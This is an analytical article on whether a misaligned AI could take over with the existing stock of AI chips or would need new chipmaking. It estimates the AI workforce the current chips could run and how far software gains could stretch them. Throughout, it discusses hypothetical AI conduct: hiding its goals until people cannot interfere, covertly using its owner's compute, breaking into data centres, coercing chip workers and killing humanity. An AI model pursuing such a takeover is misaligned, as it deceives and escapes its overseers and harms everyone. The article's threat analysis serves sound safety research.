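# Whether a misaligned AI could take over with existing chips or would need to make more

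## What a takeover could need chips for

Advanced AI systems run on specialised chips in large data centres. People design, make and install those chips and keep them powered, and no AI system can yet do all of that work alone. Researchers who study whether AI could escape human control disagree about whether this dependence would prevent a takeover. Some think an AI that cannot replace its own hardware could not turn against the people who make it without endangering itself. Others think an AI could take over with existing chips, and that people could keep working in the chip factories afterwards under the AI's control.

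A misaligned AI is a system that pursues goals its makers and users did not intend and would not accept. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), a paper on companies that delegate AI research to AI agents, describes the alignment problem as getting AI systems to pursue goals that match human values or interests. Researchers also call systems with smaller faults misaligned. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) distinguishes the sense that matters for takeover, in which a system is misaligned if it "optimizes for undesirable effects in the real world". A capable system of that kind would have an incentive to hide its objective until people could no longer interfere.

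In a takeover, AI systems gain irreversible control over humanity's future, whether or not people survive. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) lists three forms of the catastrophe: humanity loses control over its future, all humans lose the power to lead flourishing lives, or humans go extinct. Only extinction necessarily removes the people who make chips. Takeover is narrower than loss of control. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that humans can lose control through AI-caused disruption alone, without any AI gaining it. For example, an AI that wrecked the power grid and so cut off its own power would have done enormous harm, but it would not have taken over.

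Compute is computing capacity, here mainly that of AI chips in data centres. Because chips differ in power, analysts count them in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the compute of one Nvidia H100 chip. The chip stock is all the AI chips installed and working at a given time. Developers use it for training and inference. Training creates a model by adjusting its internal parameters over a huge amount of data, and inference runs the finished model to answer a question or carry out a task. Because both use the same stock, a company that has just trained a model already owns the machines to run a great many copies of it.

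A handful of firms make these chips. Nvidia designs them but owns no fabs, the factories that build circuits on silicon, so it depends entirely on other companies to make them, according to the magazine Prospect. Most of that work goes to TSMC in Taiwan, which the research group Epoch AI estimates has about 90% of the world's advanced fabrication. TSMC makes the processor and packages it with high-bandwidth memory, which feeds it data and is made by SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). About 16 weeks pass between making the processor and shipping the chip. The most advanced fabs need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines to print the finest patterns. The Dutch company ASML describes this technology as "unique to ASML" on its *Our products* page, and it shipped 48 of the machines in 2025, Tom's Hardware reported.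 ASML has 5,100 suppliers, according to its *2025 Annual Report*, and can raise its output only gradually because it relies on firms such as Zeiss and Trumpf, according to heise online's *Lithography systems*. All of these companies also depend on mines, chemical plants, power stations and shipping lines.

### Seizing, keeping and expanding

Arguments about whether an AI could "win" tend to run three different tasks together.

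Seizing control means reaching a position from which people can no longer stop the AI or take power back. This could take days, or years of quiet preparation, but it is a finite task. The AI would need to do a great deal of skilled work in a limited period, such as breaking into computer systems, persuading or bribing people, planning, and perhaps designing weapons. For this task, it hardly matters whether the chips still work a decade later.

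After taking over, an AI would have to keep control for years while chips and power equipment failed and people looked for ways to recover. It could have enough chips to take over but still need to make more to stay in control.

Expanding means building more AI, machines and power plants. How much an AI would care about expanding depends on its goals. In the scenario *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, a superintelligence (an AI far better than the best humans at nearly everything) kills off humanity because people are in the way of covering the land with factories and solar panels. An AI with that goal would need to manufacture much more than one that wanted only to protect a particular set of computers from human interference.

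An AI's goals matter to the other tasks too. AI Impacts, a research group, has argued that killing all humans would be suicide for an AI that still depended on them. The group assumes that the AI has long-term goals, which its own survival would help it achieve. It concedes that an AI without such goals might not mind dooming itself, but adds that such an AI would also have less reason to seize power. That seems right as a general tendency, though an AI with a short-sighted or badly specified goal could still do terrible damage before it shut down.

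### The two positions

The existing-chips view holds that an AI could take over using the chips already installed, better software and captured production, meaning factories and supply chains that people still run but that serve the AI's ends. Holden Karnofsky argued in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, an essay on the blog Cold Takes, that the compute used to train the first human-level AI could then run several hundred million copies of it for about a year. He treats that number as only a starting point. Software gains, meaning improvements in algorithms, data or code that get more work or ability from the same chips, would increase it further. An AI that could direct, pay, deceive or threaten the people in the fabs would not have to replace them before attempting a takeover.

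Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluator METR, wrote in a January 2026 essay that AI systems could plausibly take over the world and keep robust control of it while still depending on humans for key physical tasks. That dependence might not last. In *Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that involving humans would help a superintelligence with almost none of its problems. Their argument applies once an AI has machines as good as human hands, and leaves open how it would get through the years before then.

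The supply-chain view holds that any long-term project needs replacement hardware, and most also need growth, so a takeover would not make sense before an AI could secure its own supply of chips. AI Impacts argues that winning a conflict takes more than making the other side lose, because both sides can lose. An AI that killed the people who run the grid and make the chips would destroy the system that sustains it.

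AI Impacts also addresses the obvious replies. One is that the AI could work out how to do everything itself. AI Impacts agrees that it might, but argues that it would be risking its whole future on those skills unless it had tested them first, and that people would notice an AI practising semiconductor manufacturing much more easily than one lying about its goals. Another reply is that the AI could enslave or persuade the workers who have the skills. AI Impacts grants this but thinks it would be much harder than winning over a small, hand-picked group, because there are many such workers and they live all over the world. A commenter on the post accepts that an AI would need a habitable Earth for at least some time, but complains that AI Impacts never tries to solve the problem from the AI's side, and so overstates the obstacles by missing obvious partial fixes.

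Other writers push the supply-chain view further. The blogger dnhkng argues in *The Silicon Leash* that a superintelligence would depend on human chipmaking for at least 10 to 20 years, since an AI that took control by force would lose the cooperation of the engineers who know how to run the fabs. The estimate is based on how long human firms have taken to develop EUV machines and to catch up with one another, but the other side expects AI to change that pace. George Hotz, a programmer whose company sells a hardware product, gives a more popular version of the argument in *AI 2040 and the Cult of Intelligence* (geohot, 2026). He lists the wrong parts, failed components and slow boats that hold up anyone who makes physical things, and says that human speed is generally not the limit. Making a chip, for example, takes three months. Shahin Kaveh's *Why AI Won’t Kill Us by 2030, and Probably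 Ever* (2026) criticizes *AI 2027* in particular and accuses such scenarios of assuming that a superintelligence could duplicate global supply chains overnight.

Much of this is compatible with the existing-chips view. Kaveh argues against predictions of extinction, especially by 2030. Karnofsky defines "defeat" as AIs being able to kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone, and the last two outcomes would leave a workforce alive. A reader could accept that AIs will need people to run a chip industry for the next twenty years and still expect a takeover in five, with TSMC's engineers still at work afterward. An AI that depends on chip workers has a reason to keep them alive and working, but not to leave them or anyone else in charge.

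The writers' views overlap. In Karnofsky's story, the AIs start with existing chips, but they earn money, buy or rent more hardware and eventually build factories. Cotra thinks AIs could take control before they are independent of humans, but she also says they would need to be self-sufficient, able to maintain and multiply themselves if every human died, before they wiped out the last person. In a 2026 debate with the journalist Timothy B. Lee, *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, she guessed that today's AI population needs tens of millions of people to sustain it. Lee, who is far more sceptical about robots, agreed.

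The views conflict over the period between seizing control and securing a supply of new chips. The existing-chips view holds only if the AI can get through this period, either on a shrinking stock of chips or with the help of people it has captured. On the supply-chain view, an AI with anything to lose would not take that risk. But an AI could act before it has a fab if it is confident enough that it will have one before its chips run out. It has to weigh the risk of running out against the risk that people will shut it down or replace it if it waits.

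In *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios* (2026), Jake Steckler, a former US Army company commander, disputes takeover on grounds that don't depend on chips. An AI would have to take over existing weapons, build its own, or get militaries to stand down, and he thinks each of these is much harder than AI safety researchers suppose. If he is right, a large stock of chips would not show that an AI could take over, because AI labour is not the limiting factor.

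### Counting the AI workforce

How much AI labour a given stock of chips could supply is a matter of arithmetic, and one identity keeps the pieces apart:

W = s × K × e / k

W is the AI workforce, counted in human-equivalent workers. One human-equivalent worker is enough running AI to do one person's work on tasks the AI can perform. K is the world chip stock in H100-equivalents, and s is the share of it that the AI controls, between 0 and 1. The factor e is the software gain since today, so it is 1 now and 2 when the same chips do twice the work. k is the number of H100-equivalents that one human-equivalent worker needs today. s × K is the AI's compute, and dividing it by k converts it into workers.

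The share s rises when an AI breaks into data centres, rents capacity through human allies or secretly uses its owner's machines for its own work. It can also rise without a break-in. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* says there is a significant chance that companies will hand parts of their AI research to a misaligned agent and give it an employee's permissions. Detection, shutdown and competition from other AI systems that people still control lower s. Training also lowers s as counted here, because chips being used to train a successor model are not running workers.

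The stock of working chips, K, grows as long as people keep building data centres. Memory is currently the tightest constraint on that growth, and Epoch AI expects the shortage to last through 2027. K falls when chips fail, lose power or cooling, or are bombed. A violent takeover could therefore raise the AI's share of the chips, s, while reducing K. An AI that controlled all of the surviving chips might have fewer workers than when it controlled half of a larger stock.

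Better algorithms, more efficient code and smaller models that do the work of larger ones all raise e. Growth in e stalls when researchers run out of good ideas, or when testing the next idea takes more compute than the AI can spare.

The value of k depends on the model and the job. A large model that works through a long chain of reasoning before each step ties up more hardware than a small one that answers at once, so k is higher if a takeover requires the most hardware-intensive models than if less demanding ones can do most of the work. Because k describes today's software, any later improvement belongs in e. Lowering k for future efficiency while also raising e would count the same gain twice.

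W is a limited measure because it counts a genius the same as an average worker, although a few brilliant strategists might matter more than a million clerks. The workers it counts also can't do physical work. A million of them could write software or telephone factory managers, but people or machines would have to carry the wafers.

Even so, the identity shows exactly how the three tasks differ. Seizing control requires W to be large enough only while the attempt lasts. Keeping control requires W to stay large enough while K declines. If a fraction d of the stock fails each year and nobody replaces it, then with s unchanged, e has to grow by a factor of 1/(1 − d) every year to hold W level. Expanding is harder still, because W has to grow. Without new chips K cannot rise, and s cannot go above 1, so once an AI controls the whole stock, all further growth in W has to come from e. Cotra expects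 that AIs could grow this way at first, by reducing the compute they need to run, but would eventually exhaust pure software improvements and have to build more hardware.

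## How many AI workers the existing chips could run

Researchers can use public data to estimate two terms of the identity, the world's chip stock (K) and the hardware that one human-equivalent worker needs (k). Estimates of K are good to within a factor of about two, but estimates of k differ by a factor of several hundred, so people who disagree about the size of a possible AI workforce mostly disagree about k.

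### The world's AI chips

Nobody publishes a full count of the AI chips in use, so Epoch AI pieces one together from earnings reports, company disclosures and analysts' estimates. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, released in January 2026, put the total at more than 15 million H100-equivalents from Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. At full power, those chips alone would draw over 10 gigawatts, about twice New York City's average consumption. The servers, networks and buildings around them would roughly double that.

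Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) gives a later estimate of about 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025. Some of those chips were not yet installed. About 16 million were running at that date if installation takes three months, or about 12 million if it takes six. K counts only working chips, so these two lower figures apply.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* documentation converts chips to H100 equivalents by dividing each chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by that of the H100. Google's TPUv7 therefore counts as about 2.3 H100s, but peak speed is only a rough guide to how a chip performs in practice. Epoch also doesn't subtract retired chips, though it expects this to make little difference because most of the stock is less than two years old. The top of its uncertainty intervals is typically twice the bottom.

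The total capacity of AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Epoch AI's *AI chip production* data. Epoch AI also reports that growth in the capacity sold each quarter has slowed, from roughly sixfold in 2023 to about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI's *AI chips* page reports that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of TPUs in the third quarter of 2026 alone. That is more compute than OpenAI had in total nine months earlier. If the world stock grows about as fast in 2026 as it did in 2025, buyers will have received a total of 50 to 60 million H100-equivalents by the end of the year.

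By Epoch AI's count, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone had about a quarter of the world's total. About 72% of the compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China.

The developers of the most capable models often rent their chips, so ownership figures don't show how many they use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI was using 1.74 million H100-equivalents in December 2025, with a 90% interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million. It puts Google DeepMind at about 1.6 million, Anthropic at 1.2 million, Meta's AI lab at 1 million and SpaceXAI at 0.6 million. Together these five used about 6 million, probably less than half of the chips in operation. The rest were used to serve cloud customers, run smaller developers' models, or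 do other work such as choosing which posts and adverts to show on Instagram.

### From chips to workers

Estimating k requires deciding how much computing is equivalent to a day of human work. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (October 2025) tries to do this by comparing the number of tokens OpenAI's models could process in a day with the number a person gets through in a working day. Tokens are the words or parts of words that language models read and write.

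Epoch estimated that OpenAI had about 1.1 million H100-equivalents and used 44% of them, or about 480,000, for inference. Chips running a language model usually reach only a fraction of their peak speed, which Epoch assumed was between 5% and 30%. On that assumption, OpenAI's inference chips could perform about 10^25 arithmetic operations a day.

A model performs about two operations per token for each active parameter (an internal number it uses for that token). OpenAI has not disclosed the size of GPT-5, its leading model at the time, but Epoch guessed that it has 50 to 300 billion active parameters. Each token would then take 100 to 600 billion operations, and the chips could produce 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day.

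Epoch also estimated the daily token count from usage figures. ChatGPT was probably sending around 4 billion messages a day. At 4,000 tokens each, plus a quarter more for companies that connect to the model through their own software, that makes 20 trillion tokens. Epoch combined the two approaches to get a median estimate of 19 trillion. Google had reported about 35 trillion a day for its own models, so the estimate is at least plausible.

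The last step, converting tokens to workdays, is much less certain. Epoch used an estimate that people think at about 380 words per minute, or 240,000 tokens over eight hours. Dividing 19 trillion tokens by 240,000 gives 80 million workers. But a token from GPT-5 may be worth less than a token of human thought, so Epoch also looked at software tasks that METR had timed people doing. GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens on a task that takes a person an hour, or 800,000 to 8 million per workday. At that rate, OpenAI had between 2.4 million and 24 million AI workers.

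Epoch's combined median estimate was 7 million workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. Dividing 480,000 chips by 7 million workers gives a k of about 0.07 chips per worker, so one H100-equivalent runs about fifteen workers. Across the 90% interval, k ranges from 0.0016 to 1.2.

Seven million workers is more than three times the number employed by the world's largest employer, but only about 0.2% of the world's workers. It is also hundreds of times the combined staff of the leading AI companies, which Epoch put at around 10,000 people. So a workforce of this size could matter a great deal to AI research even if it barely affected the world economy.

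An older method compares chips with brains instead of counting tokens. If a human brain performs the equivalent of 10^15 operations per second, 10^25 operations a day would be enough for only about 100,000 brains, a seventieth of Epoch's median. That would put k at about 5. But nobody knows how many operations a brain performs, and a language model doesn't have to imitate a brain to debug a program.

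### Researchers, agents and copies

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) applies Epoch's method to AI research. Its co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and senior staff at OpenAI and Anthropic. The paper's supplement assumes that OpenAI's inference chips produce 10^13 tokens a day. It counts 500,000 tokens as one workday, because models produced that many on average in runs of up to eight hours on a benchmark of AI research tasks. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 20 million researchers. Allowing for a tenfold error in either direction, the range is 2 million to 200 million.

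This calculation uses the same approach and the same developer as Epoch's and changes only the conversion rate between tokens and work, so it does not independently confirm Epoch's result. It also assumes that AI systems as good as top researchers would need about as much computing power to run as today's systems do. If the first such systems had to think ten times longer about each problem, one developer could run only a tenth as many. Even so, the low end of the range is about a thousand times the number of researchers a frontier company employs.

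A newer count is based on the supply of high-bandwidth memory, the main bottleneck in chip production, instead of the chips' arithmetic capacity. Li and Bye (2026) describe the method in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*. It converts projected memory shipments from 2025 through 2027 into the number of Nvidia GB300 chips they could equip, then estimates how many agents those chips could serve. An agent here is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps. According to Epoch AI, the full report, *How many AI agents could run on the AI chips shipped through 2027?*, estimates that the chips could run 33 to 171 million agents at once on frontier models, or billions on efficient open models. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, puts the upper bound with cheap models at nearly 2 billion. The memory may ship before data centres are ready to house it, so the agents could arrive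 later than the chips.

These agents seem to need far more hardware than the digital workers of 2025. The stock roughly tripled in 2025, so buyers received about 13 million H100-equivalents that year. If annual sales keep growing 2.5-fold, shipments over the three years will total about 130 million. Divided among 33 to 171 million agents, that comes to 0.8 to 4 H100-equivalents each, or ten to sixty times the k of 0.07. This projection is rough, but the gap is too large to come from rounding.

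Estimates differ partly because some count concurrent agents and others count human-equivalent workers. A concurrent agent can work day and night, and may write faster than a person thinks. At 35 tokens per second, a reasonable minimum for a usable service, it would produce 3 million tokens a day. That is the daily output of twelve people if measured by human thinking speed, but less than half a day's work for one person if measured by the most token-intensive of METR's tasks. The two counts therefore can't be compared without settling how much work an agent gets done.

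Holden Karnofsky's 2022 essay on Cold Takes based its figure of several hundred million copies on the compute needed to train the AI. He assumed that the first AI able to do anything a remote worker can do would arrive around 2036, take 10^30 operations to train, and need 10^14 operations per second to run. The compute used for training could then run one copy for 10^16 seconds (about 300 million years), or about 300 million copies for one year. He adapted the training and running figures from Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report, which estimates how much compute a human-level AI might need, partly by comparison with the brain. His running figure was a tenth of that report's central estimate.

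An H100 performs about 2 × 10^15 8-bit operations per second at its peak. Doing 10^30 operations in a year would take 16 million of them at full speed, or 50 to 160 million at the 10% to 30% of peak that is more typical of inference. That is several times the stock in operation at the end of 2025, though that many could be in operation by the end of 2027 if sales grow as expected. Karnofsky's k would be between 0.17 and 0.5, which is higher than Epoch's median but well within its range. His headcount was so large mainly because he assumed a huge amount of hardware, all of it running workers.

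### A worked example

Suppose that a misaligned AI controls a tenth of the 16 million H100-equivalents running at the end of 2025. That is roughly what OpenAI was using. With no software gain, e is 1. At a k of 0.07, the identity gives:

W = 0.1 × 16,000,000 × 1 / 0.07 ≈ 23 million workers

The following table varies k tenfold in each direction, and adds the case in which the AI has every working chip in the world.

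| H100-equivalents per worker (k) | Workers on a tenth of the stock | Workers on the whole stock |
|---|---|---|
| 0.007 | 230 million | 2.3 billion |
| 0.07 | 23 million | 230 million |
| 0.7 | 2.3 million | 23 million |

The uncertainty in K matters much less than the uncertainty in k. If only 12 million H100-equivalents were running, every entry would fall by a quarter. A tenfold increase in k would cut every entry by nine tenths, leaving an AI that had captured the entire world stock with no more workers than it would otherwise have had on a single company's machines.

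All the entries assume that the chips only run workers. OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between inference and research in 2025, so the first column describes a company that has stopped training and experimenting. The value of k is also over a year old. The cost of a given level of AI performance has dropped sharply since then, which lowers k for tasks that GPT-5 could already do. However, the newest models do harder tasks, and the memory-based count suggests that k for running them as agents may be closer to 0.7 than to 0.07.

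### Why the counts differ so much

Epoch's 2025 method counts only arithmetic, but chips also spend time moving data. To write each new token, they have to read the model's parameters from memory, along with a stored record of the text the model is working on. Reading the parameters once can serve hundreds of users together, but each user needs a separate record, which grows with the length of the text. An agent working on a large program or a long correspondence can therefore take up much more memory and time than a chatbot answering a short question.

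Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates how fast Kimi K2.6, a capable open model, could generate text if it ran on all the Nvidia GB200 and GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025. Those chips made up about 40% of the world's compute. Epoch calibrated the estimate against 111 real tests, in which the hardware reached about 65% of its rated arithmetic speed and 30% of its rated memory speed. The chips could generate 20 billion tokens per second if each request contained 8,000 tokens of input, but only 500 million if each contained 128,000.

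At a million tokens per workday, the same chips and model could run 1.7 billion workers with the shorter texts or 43 million with the longer ones. The implied k rises from about 0.005 to about 0.2. Most of the jobs that matter in a takeover, such as breaking into a large network or running a company in secret, would presumably need the longer texts, so the smaller number is the safer estimate for them.

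Because H100-equivalents measure only arithmetic, they can also mislead about growth. Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run agents grew almost twice as fast as its 8-bit compute, which grew 2.6-fold. This measure of capacity also includes memory and the connections between chips. Newer chips evidently do more agent work per unit of arithmetic, so k falls as data centres install them, even if software doesn't improve. An AI limited to existing chips would miss this gain in efficiency as well as the extra chips.

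The number of AI workers also depends on the size of the model. Epoch's guesses about GPT-5's active parameters differed sixfold, which makes the number of tokens equally uncertain. The choice between a frontier model and a smaller one can matter even more, and largely explains why the same memory could support either 33 million agents or nearly 2 billion. Smaller models would be good enough for sorting stolen documents or keeping up thousands of friendly conversations, but probably not for planning the operation.

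Only some of the published headcounts account for how fast each AI would work. In 2024, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote of running millions of instances of a model, each working at "roughly 10x-100x human speed", in a passage quoted in *Counting AGIs*. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projected that by the end of 2027 a leading company would be able to run about a million copies of a superintelligence, each thinking 50 times as fast as a person. Together, the copies would do as much thinking as 50 million workers at human speed, using only 6% of the company's compute, mostly on chips specialised for inference.

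A million fast workers could finish some tasks much sooner than 50 million slow ones. If each step of a task had to wait for the one before it, the fast workers could do in about a week what would take the slow ones a year. For work that divides easily, such as searching many programs for security flaws, the two groups would do equally well. A server that handles more requests at once produces more tokens in total, up to a limit, but each user waits longer for the next token, so an operator who wants the fastest possible copies has to run fewer of them.

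Tokens are a poor measure of work. GPT-5 can translate a page with far fewer tokens than the thinking-speed measure would assign to a human translator, but on METR's software tasks it used 3 to 33 times as many as that measure would predict. An agent that tries an approach that fails and starts again also uses up tokens, and none of the counts subtract them. According to Epoch's article on the compute crunch, Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month, which Epoch converts to about a million output tokens per employee per day. By the thinking-speed measure, that is equivalent to four additional workers per employee, or 340,000 in total, and it is hard to believe that Meta got that much extra work.

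### Only the tasks that AI can do

All of the counts based on tokens apply only to tasks that AI systems can already perform. Epoch said that OpenAI couldn't do the jobs of 7 million people, because AI fails at many tasks however much computing it uses. For such tasks, k has no finite value. Karnofsky's count avoids this problem by assuming that his copies can do anything a person can do at a computer.

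AI can do much more now than in October 2025, but it still falls short of that. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Epoch AI gave six models, including the two strongest on its capability index, real tasks from its staff's work. None met the standard it expects of an employee. Chan and colleagues also note that GPT-6 failed some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks, which experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

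Such failures matter more for some plans than for others. Twenty-three million AI workers that are excellent at writing software but unreliable at running long projects could find a vast number of security flaws in a month. They might still fail at a conspiracy that required a few hundred good decisions in a row, and their numbers would help only if some of them could recognise and correct the others' mistakes.

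## How far better software could stretch a fixed stock of chips

All of the workforce estimates above hold the software gain, e, at 1. But developers keep finding ways to get more out of the same chips, and an AI that could not obtain new hardware would have to rely on such improvements for all of its growth.

Some software gains reduce the computing needed to run an AI of a given ability, so the same chips can run more copies. Other gains let AI do things it could not do before with any amount of computing. For example, a model that learns to manage a long project doesn't increase the number of copies the chips can run, but it can take on jobs that no number of copies could do before.

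More copies of an AI can be a poor substitute for better ones. Tadepalli (2026) points out in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that the two are interchangeable in standard economic models of research. Such models imply that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible. For the same reason, a tenfold rise in e would not make a takeover attempt ten times as likely to succeed.

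### What falling prices reveal

Developers don't publish e, but the falling price of AI gives some idea of how fast e has risen. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) tracks the cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games of skill. Since 2023, that cost has fallen by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. At that rate, a $50,000 car would cost $296 two years later (Roodman and Bye, 2026, *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*).

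Some prices have fallen much faster than the average of 13-fold a year. *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (Tabarrok, 2026) gives an example from GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 cost about 30 cents per question to score 75%. By mid-2026, GPT-5.6 Luna could match that score for $0.0004 per question, a roughly 725-fold drop. At the average rate, the price would have fallen less than 50-fold in that time.

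Cheaper chips explain only a little of the trend. Epoch AI estimates that the performance per dollar of newly bought AI chips rose about 49% a year from 2023 to 2025, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%. Dividing the 13-fold annual fall by 1.49 leaves a fall of about 8.7-fold a year that chip prices don't explain.

Not all of that 8.7 should be counted as a rise in e, because companies can also lower prices by cutting their profit margins, which frees no chips. Developers can also spend more compute on training to get a model that needs less compute to run, for instance by training a small model on the answers of a large one. Tadepalli cites an estimate that cutting the compute needed to run a model tenfold this way takes 10 to 100 times as much training compute. A company whose stock of chips triples every year can make that trade. An AI with a fixed stock would have to take the chips away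 from its workers, at least for the months of training.

Hans Gundlach and colleagues tried to isolate the software part in *The price of progress* (2025). They used prices of open-weight models, which anyone can download and host, so competition should keep prices close to costs. After removing the effect of better hardware, they found that the cost of a given score on GPQA Diamond fell 3.22-fold a year. Their 90% interval runs from 1.54 to 6.75, and the data cover only a few models over about a year and a half. Tadepalli gives this figure half the weight in an average with three estimates of progress in training efficiency, and gets about 2.5-fold a year.

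### Replacing a year of new chips

K and e are multiplied in the identity, so a given percentage rise in either has the same effect on the number of workers. The world's chip stock has been growing about 3.3-fold a year. If that growth stopped, a 3.3-fold software gain would add as many workers as a year's worth of new chips would have. Gundlach and colleagues' central estimate of the software gain is almost exactly 3.3-fold.

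The following table applies the different estimates to the earlier example of an AI with a tenth of the stock and 23 million workers.

| Estimate of the software gain | Gain per year | Workers after one year | Time to replace a year's chip growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roodman's price fall, less cheaper chips | 8.7-fold | 200 million | 7 months |
| Gundlach and colleagues, central estimate | 3.2-fold | 74 million | 12 months |
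| Tadepalli's average | 2.5-fold | 58 million | 16 months |
| Gundlach and colleagues, low end | 1.5-fold | 35 million | 33 months |

Even on the central estimate, a freeze on chips would slow the AI down. Better software alone would expand the workforce 3.2-fold in a year, compared with more than tenfold if the stock of chips were also growing. Software alone would also need about 16 months to match the 4.6-fold increase that Epoch AI measured each year in the capacity to run agents.

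An AI that wanted only to maintain its workforce, not grow it, could manage with software progress much slower than today's. If a tenth of the chips failed each year and nobody replaced them, e would have to rise by only 11% a year to compensate, well below every figure in the table.

But all of these rates come from years when developers were also adding hardware and people. Epoch AI reports that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, and the leading companies have more than doubled their staff each year. Nobody has observed how fast software improves when the stock of chips is fixed.

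### Whether software progress could feed itself

AI systems could in principle make up for the missing human researchers. Each software gain would let the same chips run more or better AI researchers, which would then find the next gain sooner. If this feedback is strong enough to keep accelerating progress on a fixed amount of compute, the result is a software intelligence explosion.

Software progress faces diminishing returns because researchers find the easy improvements first. Removing duplicate text from training data, for example, was an easy way to improve language models, but it can't be done again. Each further improvement tends to take more work, so the AI workforce has to grow faster than the difficulty does.

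Tadepalli's model makes this race precise. A is the level of AI technology and R is the amount of research done at a given time:

dA/dt = δ × R^λ × A^(1−β)

Here δ is a constant. When λ is below 1, doubling the research less than doubles the rate of progress, because researchers duplicate one another's work. A higher β means that the difficulty of finding new ideas rises faster. As A rises, the work that a chip can do on automated research tasks grows in proportion to A^η, and the share of research tasks that only humans can do shrinks in proportion to A^(−μ).

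The tasks also depend on one another. A team that can write code instantly still makes little progress if it takes months to decide what to try. The model measures this with σ, which shows how easily extra work on some tasks can make up for a shortage on others. Tadepalli takes σ to be below 1, so neglected tasks hold back the whole project. An explosion then requires both of these conditions:

efficiency returns = λη / β > 1

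capability returns = λμ / ((1 − σ)β) > 1

The efficiency returns are the number of times efficiency doubles when the total research done doubles. If they are above 1, each doubling of research more than doubles efficiency, which more than offsets the extra research needed for the next doubling. The capability returns are the number of times the ceiling that human-only tasks place on research doubles when total research doubles.

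If AI became more efficient but no more capable, it would do its own tasks with less and less compute while people struggled to keep up with the rest. If only its capability improved, it could take on more of the tasks, but the same chips would have to cover all of them, and the number of AI researchers would not grow. This second problem matters most for an AI with a fixed stock of chips, because only efficiency gains would let it run more researchers.

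Tadepalli estimates the returns to efficiency research by dividing the growth rate of efficiency, 0.92 a year on a logarithmic scale, by the growth rate of research staff, 0.86. The result is 1.07, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52. At that central estimate, doubling all the research done so far makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, slightly more than the factor of 2 needed to keep progress steady.

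For capability, he starts from METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human needs for tasks that an AI completes 50% of the time. It has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and he attributes 46% of that growth to software. He calculates from the lengths of METR's test tasks that each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the research work that remains for humans. He therefore estimates the capability returns at 3.45, with a 95% interval of 0.60 to 8.22.

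Both central estimates are above 1, but the first only barely. Tadepalli drew the uncertain inputs at random 200,000 times, and an explosion occurred in 49% of the draws. In another 37%, capability improved fast enough but efficiency did not. He warns that 49% is not the probability of an explosion, because the inputs only span the published evidence, much of which is weak. The draws are more useful for showing how much the outcome depends on the speed of efficiency progress. An explosion occurred in none of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

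### Other estimates of the feedback

Chan and colleagues make the simpler assumption that AI has already automated all AI research. Using estimated returns of 1.2 to 1.9 from three fields of AI, they calculate that software would first double in quality in 4.5 months, and that each later doubling would take 76% as long as the one before. After about 17 months and nine doublings, progress would be more than ten times as fast as at the start.

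Nine doublings are a 512-fold gain. If all of it went into running more copies, the AI with 23 million workers would have nearly 12 billion on the same chips. If each doubling took a constant 4.5 months, it would have about 320 million. Most of the largest workforce estimates for a fixed stock of chips therefore depend on an explosion. This calculation ignores any shortage of compute or data.

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) calculate that AI progress would sustain its own acceleration if each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, made AI research at least 15% more productive. Between early 2025 and spring 2026, the best Claude models gained 16 points, and Anthropic's engineers reported that the newer ones made them four times as productive. That comes to about 9% a point,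 below the 15% threshold, and Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers overestimated the benefit.

They also think the effect is growing, because later models have helped researchers much more than early ones did. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding AI had grown 100-fold in six months. A calculation that averages over more than a year could easily miss such a large recent change.

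A larger workforce may also help only up to a point. In a July 2026 report for Epoch AI, Phil Trammell argues that even millions of automated researchers may be held back by the difficulty of dividing up their work, coordinating it and combining the results. Training a new frontier model can also take three months or more, and adding researchers wouldn't shorten the wait. Chan and colleagues suggest that an AI could avoid this delay by repeatedly improving an existing model after its initial training, but they don't know how much improvement that would allow.

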